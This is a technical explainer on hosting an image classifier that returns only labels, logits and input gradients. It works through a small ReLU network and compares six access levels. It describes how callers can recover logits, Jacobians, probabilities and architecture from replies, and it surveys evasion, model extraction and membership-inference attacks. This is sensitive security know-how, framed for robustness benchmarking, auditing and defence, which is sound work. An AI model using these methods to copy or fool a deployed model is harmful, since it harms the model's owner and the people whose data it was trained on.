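# Serving a classifier as a black box that returns only labels, logits and gradients

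## What the package exposes and what it hides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of birds into species. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A neural network's output for a given input depends on its architecture, which is the number, size and arrangement of its layers, and on its weights, which are numbers set by training. An owner who wants to let other people use a classifier without giving them a copy can run it on a server and answer queries. The simplest such service returns only the name of a class. A fuller service also returns the raw score, or logit, for every class and the gradients of those scores, which show how each score would change if the input changed slightly. The owner does not release the architecture or the weights.

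### From an input to a label

A network with eight weights is enough to show every quantity involved. It takes two input values, x = (x₁, x₂), passes them through two hidden units and produces two scores, one per class:

z = W ReLU(Ax)

The matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and W has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and the network could only draw a straight boundary between its classes. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves its results about copying a hidden network for this same form with a single output.

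For the input x = (1, 1), the first hidden unit computes 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and the second computes −1·1 + 2·1 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The first row of W then gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gives −3 + 2 = −1. These raw scores, z = (2, −1), are the logits. The label is the class with the largest logit, here class 1.

Logits can be any size and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

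pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Since exp(2) ≈ 7.389 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.368, the network assigns a probability of about 0.953 to class 1 and about 0.047 to class 2. These probabilities measure the network's confidence, which may be badly misplaced.

Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong an answer was, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln pᵧ, where y is the correct class. If class 1 is correct for this input, the loss is −ln 0.953, or about 0.05. If class 2 is correct, it is about 3.05. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for a confident correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

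### Input gradients and parameter gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that someone could change. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01 and x₂ stays the same, the hidden values become 3.02 and 0.99, and logit 1 rises from 2 to 2.03. Logit 1 rises three times as much as x₁, so the first entry of its input gradient is 3. An input gradient has the same shape as the input, so it has two entries for this network and one per pixel value for an image classifier.

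The chain rule of calculus gives the same 3 without any nudging. It multiplies the slopes along each path from x₁ to the logit and adds the products. The path through the first hidden unit contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and the path through the second contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1. A hidden unit that ReLU had set to zero would contribute nothing. To get the gradient of the loss instead, one multiplies each logit's gradient by the slope of the loss with respect to that logit and adds the results. Deep-learning software computes these products from the output back to the input, a procedure called backpropagation, and obtains every entry of the gradient in a single pass.

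What the caller gains is a forecast. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a Python toolbox for testing how easily models go wrong, write it as

L(x + ρ, ℓ) ≈ L(x, ℓ) + ρᵀ∇ₓL(x, ℓ)

where L is the loss for class ℓ, ρ is any small change to the input and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. One gradient thus predicts the effect of every small change at once. A caller who receives only scores can still estimate it, by nudging each input value in turn, but the bill is large. For Inception v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values, *Prior Convictions* (2018) puts the cost of one such estimate at 268,204 queries. A service that returns gradients answers in one, and without the approximation error.

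Unlike the input gradient, the parameter gradient is taken with respect to the weights, with the input fixed, so it has one entry per weight. For the example network, that makes eight entries, compared with two in the input gradient. Training uses the parameter gradient of the loss to decide how to adjust each weight. The package never returns this gradient because its length would reveal the number of weights, and its entries for W would reveal the hidden values multiplied by the slopes of the loss.

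Work on gradient leakage in distributed training concerns parameter gradients, which participants send to a central server. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025), for instance, assumes an adversary who intercepts those messages and already knows the model's structure and current weights. Neither assumption holds for a caller who sends inputs to a finished classifier and receives input gradients, so findings about one kind of leak can't be assumed to apply to the other.

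### A black box that returns gradients

This arrangement can be called a "structural black box", though the term has no settled definition. The owner hides the model's architecture and weights, but callers can query its outputs, here including input gradients. They may still be able to discover the hidden structure. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* shows that a sequence of queries can expose undisclosed attributes of a network from its ordinary outputs.

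Published names for the setting conflict, mostly because some writers name it for what the owner withholds and others for what the caller receives. The closest match to the package comes from a related problem. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (2026) puts a network that reads hidden watermarks from images behind what it calls a black-box API, which conceals parameters and architecture, but assumes that the attacker can obtain gradients backpropagated from the network's output. *Prior Convictions*, by contrast, describes the white-box setting as the one in which the adversary has full access to the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. By that description, a package that exposes only this gradient is white-box.

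"Grey-box" is the obvious compromise, but its meaning is no more consistent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for limited access to a system's inner workings, but its table of audit techniques places gradient-based attacks out of reach of ordinary grey-box access. They require what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, a form of grey-box access close to white-box, in which a user can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, and one of its examples of a gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, whereas a caller of the package knows neither.

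Papers differ on whether an interface that returns logits, even without gradients, counts as a black box. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists logits among the outputs of a black box, while *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) calls an interface that returns them gray-box. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), "gray-box" means that the adversary has some of the model's parameters, which is much more access than logits provide.

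Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) draw the most useful distinction in *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations. They separate model knowledge (whether the attacker knows the parameters, architecture or training data) from interface disclosure (what the deployed system returns). They argue that calling a gradient-returning service black-box understates how much information it reveals, while calling it white-box wrongly implies access to the parameters. They call it a "gradient oracle" instead; theorists use "oracle" for something that answers a specified kind of question without revealing how. That term is clearer but still ambiguous, because *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) uses it for a procedure by which the caller reconstructs gradients from ordinary outputs. Listing what the interface returns is safer than relying on a label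 such as black-box or white-box.

### Who would use such a package

The organiser of a robustness benchmark wants to know how much someone must alter an input before a submitted model changes its answer. Rauber and colleagues define robustness as the average size of the smallest alteration that succeeds, taken over many inputs. Finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, and weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is, so they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest alteration that any of them finds. Gradients make attacks stronger because they point in the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive, and the Robust Vision Benchmark was already letting attacks query submitted models for scores and gradients in 2017. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, call that setting interesting for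 evaluating robustness but not a realistic security scenario. The organiser must also watch for masked gradients, which are zero, noisy or misleading and so make an attack fail without making the model any harder to fool. The owner, here the team that submits the model, may fear that rivals will get hold of unpublished work. Not every team has that fear, since the library that accompanies RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* contains the leaderboard's models themselves.

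A company that sells automated decisions has a different use for gradients, because customers and regulators may ask it to explain those decisions. Milli and colleagues point to growing demand for explanations in medical diagnosis, employment and criminal justice. A common form of explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered to the prediction. The most basic saliency map is the input gradient. More elaborate methods build on it, such as Integrated Gradients, which averages input gradients along a line from a reference input to the real one. Seldon's *White-box and black-box models*, a page of documentation for an explanation library, classifies that method as white-box because the library requires a model object it can inspect. The arithmetic needs only gradients, so a package that returns them would be enough to compute it.

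Milli and colleagues give three reasons for the same company to keep its model secret: the model has competitive value, people may game a model they can inspect, and it may leak sensitive information about its training data. They argue that a standard saliency-map service would effectively give the model away. If they are right, the company cannot treat the explanations as harmless, because the numbers that explain a prediction to a customer can also be used to copy the model.

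An owner who serves outside auditors has fewer callers and knows them better, but auditors ask for more access. They look for failures that ordinary test sets miss, and gradients let them search directly for inputs that cause such failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues regard many attacks that work without gradients as indirect or inefficient versions of attacks that use them. The owner worries that a leak would expose trade secrets or, if the model has dangerous uses, put the public at risk. As one remedy, Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors access through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. The package only partly fits that proposal, because an auditor could run gradient-based attacks through it but could not study the network's internal activations or retrain it on new examples to see whether dormant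 abilities surface. Whether this access is enough for a rigorous audit is disputed.

### What an attacker may want

Any of these callers might be hostile or might pass their access to someone who is. NIST's taxonomy includes attackers who want to slow or disable a service, which is a danger for any server that accepts queries. Gradients matter more to attackers who want to cause a wrong label, copy the model, or learn facts about the training data.

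In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. In the example network, the attacker would need to move x = (1, 1) far enough to close the gap of 3 between the two logits.

In model extraction, an attacker collects the model's answers to many queries and uses them to build a surrogate, a copy that behaves like the original. This harms the owner, who paid to develop the model. Oksuz and colleagues note that the surrogate can also be used to attack the training data, so the harm may extend beyond the owner.

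Facts about the training data concern people who may never have used the service. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. This can reveal private information when only certain people were eligible for inclusion. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that links cancer patients' morphological data to their reactions to a drug. An attacker who has a person's morphological data cannot use the model directly to find out whether that person has cancer, but can infer the diagnosis by establishing that the person's record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a private record, or a typical member of a class, from what the model returns.

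## Choosing what each query returns

The owner has to decide what a reply may contain before anyone can build the service. The options range from a class name alone to gradients that the caller specifies, and each richer option serves some honest callers better. A caller can often compute a richer output from several simpler replies, so for most of these options, returning more mainly reduces the number of queries the caller needs.

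Let K be the number of classes and d the number of input values. A 224 × 224 colour image has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix with K rows and d columns, where row k is the gradient of logit k with respect to the input.

In the example network, K and d are both 2. At x = (1, 1) both hidden units are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and J is the product of the two weight matrices, WA. Its rows are (3, −1) and (−4, 3). The 3 is the slope found earlier by nudging x₁, and the −4 means logit 2 falls four times as fast as x₁ rises.

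### Six access levels

An access level is a set of outputs that a caller may request. In the table, the caller chooses both y, a label that need not be the correct one, and v, a list of K numbers. For a backward call, the server multiplies each row of J by the matching entry of v and adds the results to get Jᵀv.

| Level | Call and reply | Numbers in one reply | With 1,000 classes and a 224 × 224 colour image | A legitimate use |
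|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | label(x) → class | 1 | 1 | Sorting photographs into folders |
| Top-k probabilities | topk(x, k) → k classes and their probabilities | 2k | 10 if k = 5 | Offering a person a shortlist |
| All probabilities | probs(x) → p | K | 1,000 | Sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer |
| Logits | logits(x) → z | K | 1,000 | Flagging inputs unlike the training data |
| Loss gradient | lossgrad(x, y) → ∇ₓL | d | 150,528 | Measuring robustness with standard attacks |
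| Backward call | backward(x, v) → Jᵀv | d | 150,528 | Drawing a saliency map for any class, or testing with a new loss |

Services at the lower levels are common. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a face-recognition tool that reports only a match or a mismatch. Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai, two commercial image services, returned only the top few results when Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) wrote *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*.

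Callers who receive full probabilities can do more than set a confidence threshold. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to adapt a remote image classifier to noisy or blurred photographs. The caller runs a small model locally and averages its probabilities with those of the remote classifier. The caller then uses the small model's gradients to learn a correction to add to each image. On ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs, the method raised one remote model's accuracy from 55.5% to 62.6% with a single query per image.

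That experiment also gives a reason to offer backward calls. The natural objective was to reduce the entropy of the remote classifier's prediction, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which measures how undecided the prediction is. The gradient of H wasn't available, and one standard way of estimating it took 28 queries per image and lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6% to 4.1%. Substituting the small model's gradient didn't work either, because gradients from different architectures had a similarity of about 0.0006, where 1 would mean the same direction.

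The caller could get the exact gradient of H with one backward call. The slope of H with respect to logit k is −pₖ(ln pₖ + H), which the caller can compute from the probabilities and send as v. This would have removed the need for queries to estimate the gradient, but would not necessarily have prevented the collapse in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues blame the collapse partly on entropy as an objective, which can reward confident wrong answers. A single loss-gradient call can't return the gradient of H, because the server fixes the loss and the caller chooses only the label.

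The clearest demand for logits comes from people who evaluate language models. These models score every possible next word or word fragment much as a classifier scores classes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that logits and log-probabilities let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of sampling many answers.

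A seventh level could return the whole Jacobian in one reply. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library that offers this. For a thousand classes and a 224 × 224 colour image, the reply would hold about 150 million numbers, or roughly 600 megabytes at four bytes each. One backward call returns about 0.6 megabytes, which is more reasonable to send over a network.

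### From probabilities to logits

Going down the list of scores costs nothing. A caller with logits applies softmax to get probabilities, sorts them to get the top k and reads off the label. Going up from probabilities to logits is almost as easy. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

ln pₖ = zₖ − C, where C = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The constant C is the same for every class, so the caller recovers all the gaps between logits. For the example network, the log-probabilities are about −0.049 and −3.049, which differ by 3, as the logits 2 and −1 do.

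C varies from one input to the next and can't be recovered from the probabilities. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) approximate the logits without it by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities from each one. The constant cancels, leaving each logit minus the mean of the true logits. In the example, this gives (1.5, −1.5) instead of (2, −1), an error of 0.5 in each score.

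The trick works far better on trained networks. Truong and colleagues checked three image classifiers of different designs and found that the mean true logit was within about 0.00002 of zero. The recovered logits had similarly small average errors, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 for uncorrected log-probabilities. Surrogates trained on the uncorrected values were also less accurate.

The paper presents the near-zero mean as an observation. A likely cause is the cross-entropy loss, whose derivatives with respect to the logits always sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the final layer's weights across classes, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the initial sum. If that is right, the trick should be less reliable on networks trained differently. It fails on the example network, whose weights were not trained.

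An owner who returns probabilities instead of logits withholds one number per input, the constant C by which the logits differ from the log-probabilities, and a caller can often guess it. C does not affect the label or the gaps between classes, but some monitoring systems use it to flag inputs unlike the training data, for which it tends to be lower.

Rounding the probabilities hides more information. At three decimal places, the example's probabilities become 0.953 and 0.047, and the recovered gap is 3.009, so the error is small. But any probability below 0.0005 rounds to zero, which has no finite logarithm, so that class's logit can't be recovered. In a thousand-class model, this may happen to most classes. A reply that lists only the top k classes has a similar effect, because it gives the gaps among those classes and only an upper limit for the rest.

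Less information in the reply does not always mean weaker known attacks, though. Suya and colleagues built the strongest attack then available for top-k replies, but it performed worse than attacks that use only labels. This reflects the state of the research and doesn't show that top-k replies are safer, because they include the label and a caller can use the label-only attacks on them too.

### From scores to gradients

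A caller can also compute the Jacobian J from logits by finite differences, which means nudging one input at a time and measuring how the logits change. This takes three queries for the example network. The first, at (1, 1), returns the logits (2, −1). The second, at (1.01, 1), returns (2.03, −1.04). Subtracting the first reply from the second and dividing by 0.01 gives (3, −4), the first column of J. The third, at (1, 1.01), returns (1.99, −0.97), and the same calculation gives the second column, (−1, 3).

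The method takes d + 1 queries for an input with d values, or 150,529 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The number of classes doesn't affect this count because every reply contains all the logits. The result here is exact because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and none of the small changes to the input crossed a boundary between linear pieces. On a large network some will, and making the changes smaller leads to rounding error.

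Finite differences also work on probabilities, with the same number of queries. Applying them to ln pₖ estimates its gradient, which is the negative of the loss gradient for label k. A caller who receives full, unrounded probabilities can therefore estimate the loss gradients for every label from one set of queries. If the owner returns these gradients directly, the caller gets them faster and more precisely.

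A caller who can accept a poor gradient estimate needs far fewer queries. Truong and colleagues move the input a small step in a random direction, measure the resulting change, and multiply the direction by it. They then average over as many directions as their query limit allows. With one direction, an estimate takes two queries. It is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, since almost any random direction is when d is large, but it always has a positive component along the gradient, which was enough for their purpose.

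Labels are much less useful to an attacker, because almost every small change to the input leaves the label the same. The attacker has to find an input where the label changes and search along that boundary. Juuti and colleagues compare query counts for a method that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. The median attack took about 10,000 queries with all the scores, 50,000 with only the top score and 2.7 million with labels alone.

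Backward calls return the Jacobian directly, one row at a time. If v is the one-hot vector eₖ, with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, the reply is row k, so K calls return the whole Jacobian. In the example, v = (1, 0) returns (3, −1) and v = (0, 1) returns (−4, 3). For a thousand-class model and a 224 × 224 colour image, the caller needs 1,000 backward calls, compared with 150,529 queries for finite differences on the logits.

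Offering backward calls while keeping the logits private also hides little. Integrating a logit's gradient along a path between two inputs gives the change in that logit, so the caller learns every logit up to one fixed constant per class. The example network has no constant terms, so the gradients at a single point are enough. Multiplying J by x = (1, 1) gives the logits, 3 − 1 = 2 and −4 + 3 = −1.

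### What a loss gradient leaves out

Between scores and backward calls sits the loss gradient, and it looks like a sensible compromise, since it serves the standard robustness attacks and the caller never sees a single row of J. To find out what it withholds, write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits:

L = −ln pᵧ = −zᵧ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of the second term with respect to logit k is pₖ. The first term contributes a further −1 when k is y and nothing otherwise. The slopes therefore form the vector p − eᵧ, and the chain rule gives

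∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − eᵧ)

For the example network at (1, 1), p is about (0.953, 0.047). If the caller picks label 1, p − e₁ is about (−0.047, 0.047). Multiplying the rows (3, −1) and (−4, 3) by those weights and adding the results gives a loss gradient of about (−0.332, 0.190). If the caller picks label 2, the weights are about (0.953, −0.953) and the loss gradient is about (6.67, −3.81).

Subtracting the first loss gradient from the second cancels the p terms and leaves Jᵀ(e₁ − e₂), which is row 1 of the Jacobian minus row 2. In the example, the difference between the gradients is (6.67, −3.81) − (−0.332, 0.190) = (7, −4), which matches the difference between the rows, (3, −1) − (−4, 3) = (7, −4). The same subtraction works for any two labels, so K loss gradients, one per label, give every difference between rows.

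A caller with only loss gradients cannot recover the part that all the rows of J share. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each row of J by the same vector. The probabilities stay the same because softmax is unaffected by a shift common to all classes. The loss gradients also stay the same because the entries of p − eᵧ add up to zero, so the shared vector cancels. In the example, the caller cannot tell whether the rows are (3, −1) and (−4, 3) or (7, −4) and (0, 0).

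This gives an exact account of what the caller can and can't reconstruct. For any v whose entries add up to zero,

Jᵀv = −Σᵧ vᵧ ∇ₓLᵧ

where ∇ₓLᵧ is the loss gradient for label y. The caller can assemble the answer to that backward call from loss gradients, but has no way to assemble it when the entries of v add up to anything else. The entropy gradient above has entries that add up to zero. So does the gradient of the gap between two logits, which is what someone trying to change the label would want. Protecting the shared part costs an attacker very little.

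Loss gradients also reveal the probabilities, so an owner who lets callers choose the label for a loss gradient probably can't keep the probabilities hidden. The loss gradients for all the labels, each weighted by its label's probability, always sum to zero, so the caller can recover the probabilities by finding the weights that make the gradients cancel. In the example, the two loss gradients point in opposite directions, and the first is 0.0498 times as long as the second. That ratio is p₂/p₁, and its logarithm is −3, which is again the gap between the logits. With more classes, the caller solves a set of linear equations. These have one solution if the gradients satisfy no other such relation, though rounding may make it inaccurate for very unlikely classes.

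A stronger restriction is to fix the label, so that the server returns the loss gradient only for the predicted class. The caller then gets a single combination of rows and can't separate them when there are more than two classes. With two classes, the restriction gives no protection against a caller who also has the probabilities. Dividing the gradient (−0.332, 0.190) by the other class's probability, 0.0474, gives (−7, 4), which is the full difference between the two rows with its sign reversed.

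Loss gradients are also least reliable for the predicted class. If W were seven times larger, the gap between the logits would be 21 and p₂ would be about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so it would store p₁ as exactly 1. A server that computes p − e₁ directly would then get zero for the first entry instead of a tiny negative number, and would return a gradient along (−4, 3) when the true loss gradient points along (−7, 4). A benchmark run in good faith would use the wrong direction. A backward call avoids this problem because the caller sends v = (−1, 1).

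### Why "black-box" and "white-box" do not describe the package

Both terms combine what a person knows about the model with what the interface discloses, which Oksuz and colleagues treat separately. The two usually go together, because computing gradients normally requires the weights, and people without them have to work with scores. The package separates the two by letting people query gradients without having the weights.

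In an earlier scheme for grading access, Juuti and colleagues describe an API as three functions in a row: a preprocessor that formats the image, the network itself and a postprocessor that trims the output. They grade black-box access by how much the postprocessor trims. "Maximum information" means all the probabilities or logits, "partial information" means the top k, and the lowest grade is the label alone. Gradients appear only under white-box access, where the client knows every function and can use them to calculate gradients. The package's callers know none of the functions but still receive gradients, which is more than "maximum information" includes.

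The preprocessor in that scheme also matters for the package. If it divides pixel values by 255, the gradient with respect to the uploaded image is 255 times smaller than the gradient with respect to the image that reaches the network, so the specification has to state which gradient the server returns.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, dated March 2025, comes closer because it lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately. The package's callers count as black-box attackers based on their knowledge. They also have "query access", but NIST defines that capability as receiving labels or model confidences. It divides black-box evasion into attacks that use confidence scores or logits and attacks that use only labels. Neither group covers a server that returns gradients. NIST could include the package by adding gradients to the list of possible replies, without changing the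 definition of black-box.

Software for testing classifiers already separates access to gradients from access to weights. Nicolae and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full access to the architecture and parameters, but their library's interface for white-box attacks requires a classifier to provide loss gradients and class gradients. An attack that uses only that interface could run against the served classifier without access to its weights.

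Schemes written for auditors and investigators group types of access differently. Charnock and colleagues put logits under grey-box access and gradients under white-box access. Their white-box category also includes internal activations and fine-tuning on a custom loss, which the package doesn't offer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by the records they hold. Under this scheme, a business that builds the package into its own product and keeps the logs would have grey-box access, even if the server returned only labels.

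Oksuz and colleagues replace the single term "black-box" with a list of six things to state: the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how they obtain explanations, any outside data they have, and how many queries they can send and whether they can adapt them. An entry for the package might describe an attacker who wants a wrong label, knows nothing about the architecture or weights, receives labels and logits, gets gradients directly from the server, has a set of public images, and may send 10,000 queries, choosing each one based on the result of the last. This description gives different readers the same picture of the attacker.

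Their scheme classifies gradients in two ways. The definition of model knowledge lists them alongside parameters and architecture, but the discussion that follows treats a service that returns gradients as disclosing information while keeping the parameters hidden. The second reading suits a black-box service, because the owner chooses to include gradients in replies and can stop doing so.

Switching off gradient calls may not be enough to keep explanations from an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish explanations that the target releases from those that an attacker derives from predictions. Switching off the calls stops only the first kind. An attacker can still derive the second with d + 1 score queries per input, or fewer for a rough estimate. They also describe a case in which an explanation produced for one person later reaches someone else through sharing, interception or theft.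 This can happen to old gradient replies that an owner keeps in a log, and a limit on queries doesn't prevent it.

One way to measure what an explanation gives away is to compare the same attacker with and without it, holding everything else fixed, including the number of queries. How much the explanation adds depends on that number. With 1,000 queries, a caller who can make backward calls can get the whole Jacobian of a thousand-class model at one 224 × 224 colour image, while a caller who has only logits can measure about one column in 150. With 150,529 queries, both callers can get the whole Jacobian, apart from rounding.

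## Why architecture and weights are withheld

A caller who can make backward calls can compute the slope of every class score at any input, which is often why people want a model's weights. An owner who grants gradient access still has reason to withhold the weights, because they would let the caller use, change and inspect the model in ways that gradient access doesn't allow. The architecture is harder to keep secret, because ordinary replies carry information about it.

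### What the weights would add

Someone who has the weights can run the classifier on their own computer as often as they like, and nobody sees the queries. This matters most when they are looking for an input that fools the model, because they can test candidates privately and send the owner's server only the one that works. If they had to use the package, every failed attempt would reach the server, where a long run of near-identical images might look suspicious.

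Someone who has the architecture and weights can also give the model away or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning needs parameter gradients, which the package never returns. A caller can partly make up for this by training a second network that alters inputs before they reach the classifier. A backward call returns gradients with respect to the input, and the chain rule lets the caller use these to train the second network. The combined system still needs the owner's server for every prediction, so the caller can't pass on a working copy or keep using it after the owner closes the account.

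Intermediate activations are the values that hidden units compute on the way to the logits. In the example network at x = (1, 1), they are 3 and 1. A caller cannot work them out from logits and gradients alone, however many queries they make, because networks with different activations can return the same logits and gradients. The caller can recover at most a network that behaves identically. For example, doubling the first row of A to (4, 2) and halving the first column of W to (0.5, −0.5) changes the first hidden value from 3 to 6 but leaves every logit and input gradient unchanged.

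Parameter gradients are also used outside training, for instance in influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a prediction. Oksuz and colleagues class such explanations as privileged access, meaning that people normally get them while training or debugging a model, not through a prediction service. In the example network, parameter gradients would easily reveal the hidden values. For label 1 at (1, 1), the gradient for the first row of W is about (−0.142, −0.047). Dividing it by −0.047, the slope of the loss with respect to logit 1, gives the hidden values 3 and 1.

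### What the owner keeps by hosting

Most of the owner's control comes from routing every query through the server. Charnock and colleagues, writing about outside evaluators of advanced AI models, list safeguards that other industries already use with auditors. These include audit trails that record who connected and what they did, accounts that expire automatically, and "least privilege", which limits each person to the access their task requires. For the package, least privilege could mean giving a benchmark organiser loss gradients and an ordinary customer only labels. Non-disclosure agreements and written rules of engagement add legal force.

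These controls take staff time, and they weaken once a copy exists.

| Control | While the owner hosts the model | After someone copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Shows who sent which queries | Old records survive and may help trace the copying; use of the copy leaves no record |
| Query limits | Slow down attacks that need many replies | Do not apply to the copy |
| Identity checks | Tie each account to a person or company | The owner still knows who had access before, but not who uses the copy |
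| Contracts | Forbid copying and misuse | Still bind those who signed; usually do not bind a stranger who obtains the copy |
| Revocation | Ends an account's access at once | Stops further queries to the server but does not disable the copy |

How much past query logs help depends on how someone copied the model. A caller who builds a surrogate from the classifier's replies has to send queries first, so the logs may contain most of the evidence. If an employee or intruder takes the weight file, the logs may show nothing unusual.

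An owner can also give up control without theft. Some companies explain a complicated model by publishing a simpler one that imitates it. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the privacy risk from the simpler model persists after release, and that controls on individual queries can no longer limit that risk.

### Whether the architecture stays secret

Hosting a classifier keeps callers from getting the weight file, but an owner may also want to hide the design. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) tested whether that is possible. The researchers trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The networks varied in 12 attributes, of which eight concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers, and four concerned the training method and data. The researchers discarded networks with less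 than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into ensembles, which gave them 11,282 classifiers.

Researchers trained a metamodel, a network that predicts a classifier's attributes from its outputs, on 5,000 digit classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others. Its input for each classifier was the ten class probabilities for each of 100 digit images. Its predictions were right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. It was most accurate at detecting max pooling (94.9%) and dropout (94.6%), two optional design features. It was less accurate at predicting the number of convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters (67.1%, compared with 33.3% by chance).

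Average accuracy fell to 39.5% when the classifier returned only labels, because good digit classifiers nearly always give the same top answer. It was 54.4% when the classifier returned the least likely digit instead. With full scores, accuracy rose to 80.1% when the researchers optimised the query images as well as the metamodel.

These results depend on two favourable conditions. The metamodel chose from a fixed list of attributes, and the networks it was trained on had learned from the same collection of digits as the targets. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of removing the second condition. A metamodel trained on classifiers of cartoons was right about 80% of the time on other cartoon classifiers, but only about 40% on classifiers of photographs or sketches, which is roughly chance. The paper's own method, which looks for patterns in the replies that hold across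 different kinds of image, scored between 48% and 57% on unfamiliar kinds. An attacker who doesn't know the training data therefore learns only a little about the design.

Picking a design from a short list is easier. Oh and colleagues also tried to identify which of five architecture families each of 19 public classifiers belonged to, all trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With 100 queries they were right 90.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. This attack may be the more realistic threat, since many owners start from a published design.

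A caller can also infer the size of a ReLU network from its gradients without a metamodel. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a boundary in input space, and the gradients jump there. In the example network, the second hidden unit is on at (1, 1) and off at (1, 0.4), because −1 + 2·0.4 is negative. Between those points, the rows of the Jacobian change from (3, −1) and (−4, 3) to (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Crossing that unit's boundary anywhere else changes the Jacobian by the same amount, apart from the sign, while the first unit produces a different jump. A caller who searches widely and finds only these two jumps can conclude that the network has two hidden units.

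In deeper networks the jumps are harder to sort by layer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, do this from raw outputs alone, without gradients. Earlier attacks of this type could recover a network's weights, but nearly all of them assumed that the attacker knew its depth and the width of each layer. Shen and colleagues start by guessing that the first hidden layer has one unit. They run part of the weight-recovery attack for each guess, raising it by one each time, until they can tell from the results that it is right. One sign is that when the guess exceeds the true width by three, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

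The largest network Shen and colleagues report in detail has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs, or about 55,000 weights and biases. They recovered its architecture and parameters in 44 minutes with roughly 8.4 million queries. A caller of the package might need fewer, because two backward calls, one on each side of a boundary, would measure how sharply a score bends in every direction at once. Shen and colleagues use three outputs to measure the bend in one direction. Their method covers only fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. They leave convolutional networks, the usual choice for images when Oh and colleagues did their work, as an open problem.

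Logits can reveal part of the model's design. The final layer usually computes them by multiplying the last hidden layer's output by a matrix and adding a constant, so the differences between replies span at most as many independent directions as that hidden layer has units. A caller who collects thousands of replies from a thousand-class model and finds only 512 independent directions has probably found the width of its last hidden layer. This method doesn't reveal the width if the layer has more units than the model has classes. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators of language models may be able to learn hidden dimensions from log-probabilities. Language models are more exposed because they score a very large number of possible next words.

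A model's owner shouldn't count on the architecture staying secret. The evidence that it can be recovered is strong for small fully connected networks and for cases where the attacker chooses from a short list of candidates, but much weaker for a large custom design trained on private data.

### Secrecy as a defence

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to classifiers, the principle means that a claim of robustness should hold against someone who knows the architecture and any defence built into it. Otherwise the claim may fail as soon as an employee leaks the design or someone infers it from the classifier's replies. Casper and colleagues similarly say that surviving white-box attacks gives greater assurance of robustness than surviving black-box ones.

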